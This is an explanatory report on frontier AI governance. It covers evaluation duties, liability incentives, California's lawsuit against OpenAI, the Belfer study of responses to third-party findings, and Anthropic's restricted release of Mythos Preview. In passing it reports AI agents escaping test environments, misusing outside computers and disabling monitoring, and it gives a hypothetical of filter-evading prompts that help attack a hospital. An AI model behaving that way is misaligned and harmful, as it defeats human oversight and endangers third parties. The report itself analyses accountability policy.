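About half of the prohibitions on uses are legally binding, compared with a fifth (roughly five) of those on capabilities. None of the 127 prohibitions specifies a capability threshold at which it takes effect. Their wording also varies. To prevent loss of control, documents from the United Arab Emirates state that AI shouldn't autonomously hurt or deceive people, while guidance from New South Wales in Australia calls for limits on self-replication and a way to switch the system off, so a developer could not use one test to show compliance with both.

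The mapping found the same weakness in rules about testing. Of 136 provisions on evaluation and verification, only six are in binding law, and only two of those, Article 55 of the AI Act and a provision in South Korea's Framework Act, require the model's developer to carry out evaluations. The paper's abstract says no jurisdiction outside the EU has such a duty, which conflicts with the paper's own account of the Korean law. Ninety provisions allow or require self-assessment, and thirty allow an independent assessor. Tests of human uplift appear only twice.

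One reason governments focus on how AI is used is that a country can punish someone who makes sexual images of children with AI, but may be unable to inspect a model that a company trained abroad. But officials usually can't enforce a rule about use until someone has broken it, which is too late for an attack that cannot be undone.

The figures measure what documents say rather than how they are applied. Schwab and colleagues generally counted each section of a document once, so a long guideline can count for more than a short but powerful law. Non-binding guidance can also have real force, and one Japanese expert told them that companies in Japan read ministry guidance as meaning "obey". But the figures are consistent with a separate review, World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which assessed 24 countries and found most of them better prepared in their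 institutions than in evaluation, verification and accountability.

### Test results as evidence

Courts can use evaluations even where no law requires them. In a negligence case, a US court may ask whether the defendant failed to take a precaution that was worth its cost. Judge Learned Hand expressed the idea in 1947 as a comparison:

B < P · L

Leaving out a precaution looks careless if its burden (B) is smaller than the expected loss, which is the probability of the harm (P) times its size (L). This is the same comparison as the rule for acting on an uncertain threshold, p > C/H, but applied after the event. A test result is evidence about P, and its date helps show what the developer knew when it made its decision.

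Suppose Larkfield releases its model without safeguards after the 7 break-ins in 20 runs, and a criminal uses it to shut down a hospital. The hospital could use the result to show that such an attack was foreseeable. It would still have to prove that the criminal used Larkfield's model and that safeguards would probably have prevented the attack. Larkfield could reply that nobody was defending its test network. A judge might also have to decide whether expert evidence based on the test is reliable enough to admit. US federal judges can consider, among other things, whether a method has a known error rate and whether other specialists accept it. A record of all 20 runs would help the judge assess the error rate.

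The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleges that the July attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Evidence that the models were good at hacking would not prove this on its own, since a dangerous model in a secure environment may harm nobody. The state also has to show that OpenAI had reason to expect an escape. It alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's computers.

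The complaint says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure would be more informative with the dates of the incidents and the total number of tests. Incidents before July could show that the company had been warned, while later ones are better evidence of a continuing danger.

California is suing OpenAI for unfair business practices and public nuisance rather than ordinary negligence, so the state also compares what OpenAI told the public about its safeguards with what the company allegedly knew. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has published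 detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

A court can also obtain evidence that a voluntary evaluator cannot, by ordering a company to hand over documents and making its staff answer questions under oath. But this takes time. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the attorney general's subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

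### Does the law reward ignorance?

A developer may prefer not to run a test if a worrying result could help a plaintiff. Publishing findings carries a similar risk. Boone reports that Bonta's case cites OpenAI's disclosure that agents had disabled monitoring inside the company, and its research on why more capable models are harder to supervise. Other companies may decide to write less down.

An invented example shows how strong the incentive could be. A test costs $1 million, and there is a 20% chance that it will reveal a danger that costs $50 million to fix. The expected cost of testing, and of fixing what it finds, is

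1 + 0.2 × 50 = $11 million

If the company doesn't test, a dangerous model has a 10% chance of causing $1 billion of harm. The expected harm is 0.2 × 0.1 × $1 billion, or $20 million, so society would want the company to test. But suppose that victims could recover at most $300 million, and that without a test result they would win only half the time. The company's expected cost of not testing is then

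0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 300 = $3 million

Ignorance saves the company $8 million. Courts can reduce the saving by asking what a developer should have known as well as what it did know. If victims always won, the expected cost of ignorance would double to $6 million, still less than $11 million.

A duty to test adds a penalty for not testing that applies even if no accident happens. A single fine of $1 million, the maximum per violation under SB 53, would be too small to change the decision here, even if the state always caught the company. The EU could fine a company with a turnover of $10 billion up to $300 million, and a 3% chance of the full fine would be enough to change the decision.

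The duty also has to cover the quality of the test, because a company can avoid bad results by testing carelessly. A regulator could require a minimum effort, complete records and an outside check of a sample of the work. The duty would have to include models that the public never sees, since the July attack came from experimental ones. SB 53 is weaker on these points because it mostly requires developers to follow their own frameworks.

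Lawmakers could instead protect test results from use in court. That would encourage candour, but it would also deprive victims of some of their best evidence. It is easier to defend a narrower protection that gives developers credit for promptly reporting and fixing a problem, but doesn't cover those that find one and do nothing. A related rule in US federal courts generally prevents plaintiffs from using a defendant's later repairs to prove negligence.

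### Proposals for compulsory outside assessment

California's legislators have begun to address the shortcomings of SB 53. *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) describes the ASSURE Act, a bill from 7 December that would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development, the stage at which the July attack happened.

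A second bill from the same day, SB 27, is closer to an order to slow down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, says it would limit the share of computing power that companies spend on AI research and development, set minimum spending on safety, delay the use of new models for AI research, and let the government limit how fast capabilities advance. Mowshowitz supports both bills but expects good objections to SB 27's main provisions. He says he would not have endorsed such a bill a year earlier, for fear that officials would implement it badly.

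Another proposal is an industry standards body with government supervision. US finance has one called FINRA, which brokers must join. It can fine or expel them, and a federal agency supervises it. An AI version could draw on the companies' expertise and update its tests faster than a legislature could, but the companies might use it to keep the tests easy. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, concludes from the history of financial regulation that such bodies can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight. *Advocates Say Last Thing That Should Be Allowed Is Letting Billionaire Tech* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that advocates object more broadly to letting technology executives regulate themselves.

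The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US civil-liberties group, is wary even of assessments by outsiders. Its *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could miss the most important ways in which AI causes harm, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect companies more than the public. An auditor who checked only for catastrophic risk under SB 53 could neglect harms such as unfair hiring, because the law's definition starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Assessments could also protect companies more than the public if courts treated a certificate as proof that a company had been careful.

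CDT's main cautionary example is New York City's 2021 law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had posted an audit. The other 373 didn't necessarily break the law, because the law let employers judge for themselves whether their tools were covered. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether an employer without a posted audit was exempt or had ignored the law.

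These objections are mostly about design, and CDT accepts that outside assessment can reduce conflicts of interest. In earlier recommendations, CDT (2025) advised policymakers to decide what an assessment is for before choosing how independent and how specific it should be. A narrow test with a clear standard makes a company easier to hold to account, but it can crowd out broader investigation. A law could require both, with fixed tests for known dangers and some time for auditors to look for others.

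## Do companies and governments act on what evaluators find?

An auditor can look for the right dangers, with good access, and still write a report that changes nothing. The Ada Lovelace Institute warned in *Under the radar?* (2024) that the policy proposals of the time let companies choose which evaluations to run and did not ensure that the results led to meaningful action. In November 2026, Harvard's Belfer Center published *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, in which Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler tried to count how often anyone had acted on such results.

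### From 1,120 findings to 25 responses

The researchers collected reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, then narrowed down the contents in steps.

| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Evaluation reports | 449 |
| Distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard | 211 |
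| Findings that met criteria for significant risk, which the researchers had set in advance | 179 |
| Significant findings with no specific and proportionate public response from the company | 154 |

About four-fifths of the findings dropped out at the third step. Many findings give a developer nothing to fix, such as a report that a model failed to break into a simulated network, so this drop is less alarming than it sounds. The researchers used the developers' own published safety frameworks to decide what counted as a hazard, so companies can't easily object that they were judged by someone else's standard.

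A response counted only if the company took a specific step, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access. The company also had to document the step publicly and explicitly credit the finding. By this definition, companies did not respond to 86% of the significant findings and responded to the other 25.

Governments did little better. The researchers found some policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%), and only one case involved binding action.

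### What a missing response can hide

A company may have fixed a problem without announcing it. It may not want to tell attackers where to look, or a later round of training may have removed the flaw by accident. If companies quietly dealt with a share q of the 154 findings, then

share acted on = (25 + q × 154) / 179

If companies acted on 20% of the significant findings that have no documented response, they acted on 31% of all significant findings. If they acted on half of them, the overall figure is 57%. The study can't show which figure is closer to the truth. The 25 documented responses also don't show that the fixes worked.

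The definition also counts a company as not having responded if it published a convincing explanation of why a finding was wrong but changed nothing. The study appeared less than four months after the August 2026 findings, which limited the time for a response. Several findings can also share one cause, so a company that ignored one weakness might account for more than one of the 154.

Errors in classification are less likely to overturn the result. The researchers may have counted some findings that didn't pose a significant risk, but 129 of the 154 would have to be removed for that reason before the share without a response fell to half.

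Companies also say little in public about AI risks in general. *Unmitigated?* (2026) found that 32 of the world's 100 largest companies did not publicly acknowledge any AI risks, and estimated that 62% of the largest 1,000 did not. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers didn't intend. Because so many companies say nothing, a company's silence is weak evidence about what it does in private.

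It matters more for accountability, because outsiders can't distinguish a company that secretly made a repair from one that ignored the report. The repair still makes the model's users safer. The 86% is therefore a poor estimate of how much danger remains, but a much better estimate of how rarely companies respond publicly to evaluators.

No developer seems to have replied publicly to the study by early December. In earlier statements of the industry's general view, Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to confirm or build confidence in safety claims, for use "where appropriate", and OpenAI likewise describes them as additional evidence for claims about capabilities and safeguards. Both descriptions fit an evaluator who helps support a developer's claims more than one whose findings the developer has to answer.

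The figure for binding action is low because hardly any government could order a fix during most of the period. Counting policy uptake one finding at a time may also miss gradual influence, as when legislators write a law because of years of test results but cite none of them.

Some campaigners doubt that this influence is large. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* argues that the theory of how evaluations lead to change is broken. It draws on experience at ControlAI, a campaign group, where evaluators' studies were much less central to the group's work than a statement in which leading experts warned of human extinction. That is one group's experience, and a campaign for broad limits on AI needs less technical detail than a regulator deciding whether a particular filter is good enough.

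### Why Anthropic held back Mythos Preview

Test results sometimes change important decisions. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available because it was so good at hacking. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running the system. Another was in a line of video software that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

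Anthropic gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The aim was for them to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use, after which participants would pay.

Sceptics suspected that claims about Mythos were exaggerated, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence. The review distinguishes between two steps an attacker needs, finding a flaw and writing an exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw).

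Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks into an index and found that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some people had thought the two models were equal, partly because they were looking at an earlier version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on several of the benchmarks.

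The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. At 21 notable organisations, the number of newly recorded high-severity and critical flaws was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But the partners had also begun spending far more on looking for flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones with the same budget. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited program that other AI tools had already scanned, and raised four false alarms. Epoch thinks the model's advantage here may lie mostly in raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws are serious.

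The UK government's AI Security Institute reached a similarly mixed view. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* calls the model a step up from earlier ones, but Quinn reports for the technology news site DIGIT that the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

The evidence on exploits was enough to justify the delay, because a model that quickly turns known flaws into working attacks leaves defenders less time to patch them, even if it finds no new flaws. Epoch expects that wide access to such a model would have forced software makers to patch much faster or suffer many more successful attacks. The delay gave defenders a head start.

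Mythos Preview is only a partial counterexample to the Belfer study, because the study counted responses to outsiders and Anthropic was responding mainly to its own tests. It is still an example of a documented response, since Anthropic said what it had found, what it would restrict and why.

### Could outsiders have compelled the decision?

Anthropic restricted the model's release even though its own safety framework did not require it to. A comment on the LessWrong post *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier, what do I think?* quotes the model's system card, in which Anthropic states that the decision "does not stem from" the requirements of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The commenter gives two readings of this. The harsher is that the policy had failed to control a dangerous release. The kinder is that Anthropic saw a specific hacking threat that called for a limited release, although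 the model was not dangerous in the wider sense that the policy was meant to address.

On either reading, Anthropic could apparently have sold the model to anyone under the AI laws then in force. A general release would not have broken its framework, so California could not have penalised it for breaking its own promises. The European Commission had no enforcement powers until August. Anthropic was talking to US officials about what the model could do, but in its announcement it described these talks as an offer of help rather than a request for permission.

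Anthropic was just as free to end the restriction. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* stated that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. On 9 June the company released a newer and slightly more capable model in two forms. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5 as the version for general use, with safeguards that block work in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. It says Claude Mythos 5 is for a small number of trusted partners and has the relevant safeguards lifted.

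The restriction on models of this class lasted about two months, and the company that imposed it also decided when the replacement safeguards were good enough. Those decisions may all have been right, but a less patient developer with the same test results could have released its model in April, and the public would have had no better means of stopping it.

### After a finding in other industries

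The process for fixing the software flaws that Mythos Preview discovered was clearer than it is for most flaws in AI models. Anthropic reported its three main examples to the software's maintainers, who fixed all three. For many of the others, it published a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint that lets it prove later what it knew, and promised to release the details once a fix was ready.

Outside researchers who find ordinary security flaws can get help contacting the company and often receive a reward. A speaker in *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* says that Google alone paid $12 million in such rewards in one year. For most other flaws in AI systems, the speaker found no legal protection for researchers, little shared infrastructure for reporting them and hardly any rewards, though OpenAI and Anthropic had begun to offer some.

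Regulated industries go further, because the law obliges somebody to respond. The table gives one route from each of four US industries.

| Industry | Who must respond, and by when | Who checks the fix | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | A manufacturer that receives a warning letter, normally within 15 working days | The Food and Drug Administration, often with a new inspection | Seizure of products, a court order, or refusal to approve new drugs |
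| Aviation | Aircraft operators, by the deadline in an "airworthiness directive" about an unsafe type of aircraft | Mechanics who certify the work, and government inspectors | The aircraft may not legally fly |
| Nuclear power | The plant's operator, usually within 30 days of a notice of violation | Inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Fines, or an order to shut down |
| Financial auditing | An audit firm criticised for poor quality controls, within 12 months | The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board | The board publishes criticisms it had kept private |

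A developer has no deadline for fixing a problem found in a voluntary evaluation. Usually nobody checks the fix, and a company that doesn't make one risks little more than bad publicity.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) points out that the plan to embed evaluators in AI companies borrows from nuclear inspection, where some inspectors work at the plant. The two roles are similar mostly in where people work. A nuclear inspector who finds a violation reports to an agency that can close the plant, whereas an embedded evaluator reports to the public or to the company's board, within limits the company has agreed to.

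The law can require a response to recommendations without making them binding. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, can't compel anyone to adopt its recommendations. But the Secretary of Transportation must by law reply in writing within 90 days to any recommendation received from the Board, saying whether the department will act and, if it refuses, why.

These arrangements can fail to fix a problem even when every formal step is completed on time. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, the US aviation regulator issued an emergency directive nine days later and gave operators three days to comply. The directive changed the instructions to pilots but left the faulty software in place, and a second aircraft crashed in March 2019, killing 157. Comparing the rules also does not show that drug makers or airlines fix a larger share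 of their problems than AI developers do. Someone would have to repeat the Belfer count in those industries to find out.

### Which steps AI could adopt now

The Belfer Center researchers conclude that formal mechanisms for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up could make AI companies more consistent. Some of these would be much easier to introduce than others.

Companies could be required to reply to an evaluator's findings even if their products keep changing and there is no agreed standard of safety. A named person at the company would have to state within, say, 30 days whether the company accepts the finding, what it will do and by when. The company could disagree, or ask to keep details of an attack secret for a fixed time. Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators typically work under confidential contracts whose terms regulators rarely see, so the law would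 need to ensure that a regulator gets a copy of the reply.

Checking whether a developer has fixed a problem is harder. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports the researcher Chowdhury's argument that problems in AI systems are hard to correct because the systems are probabilistic and it is difficult to identify exactly how they cause harm. Suppose an evaluator sends Larkfield, the invented developer, 40 prompts that get its model to help attack a hospital. Larkfield adds a filter, and all 40 now fail. The evaluator then writes 40 new prompts using the same trick, and 12 of them work. Retesting only the original prompts would have suggested a complete repair, but attacks of this kind still work around 30% of the time. Evaluators should therefore hold back some of their attacks for the second test, a precaution that a drug inspector returning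 to a dirty factory does not need.

A fix may also disappear in the next version of the model. Regulators can rely on a replaced aircraft part staying replaced, but AI companies often update their systems without giving outsiders access for a new assessment, according to Brundage and colleagues. One answer is to attach the duty to the finding, so that Larkfield would have to repeat the check on each new version and report the result until a reviewer agreed that the problem no longer mattered. The questions would stay the same as the model changed, but each change would require more testing.

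Penalties for failing to fix a danger depend most on agreed standards. A drug inspector can cite the manufacturing rule that a factory broke, but the Ada Lovelace Institute found in 2024 that evaluators had no agreed terminology or methods for assessing the models underlying most AI products. Until a common standard exists, regulators can hold each developer to its own framework, as California's law does.

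Such a standard may eventually come from the industry. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed a body that would test advanced models before release. The discussions followed a proposal from Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, for a body modelled on the finance regulator FINRA. Testing before release would not settle who must respond when an outsider finds a problem afterwards.

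Deadlines from other industries may also be too long for AI. An audit firm has twelve months to improve its quality controls. Over the same period, the time horizons METR measures could double three times, and a developer could replace the model in question more than once.

Replying to adverse findings would take developers little work. The 211 adverse findings in the Belfer study appeared over 42 months, or about five a month across all developers. A legal duty to reply would attract more reports, and a regulator would need to filter out those without usable evidence. Even if developers had been required to answer all 1,120 findings, the total would have been about 27 a month.
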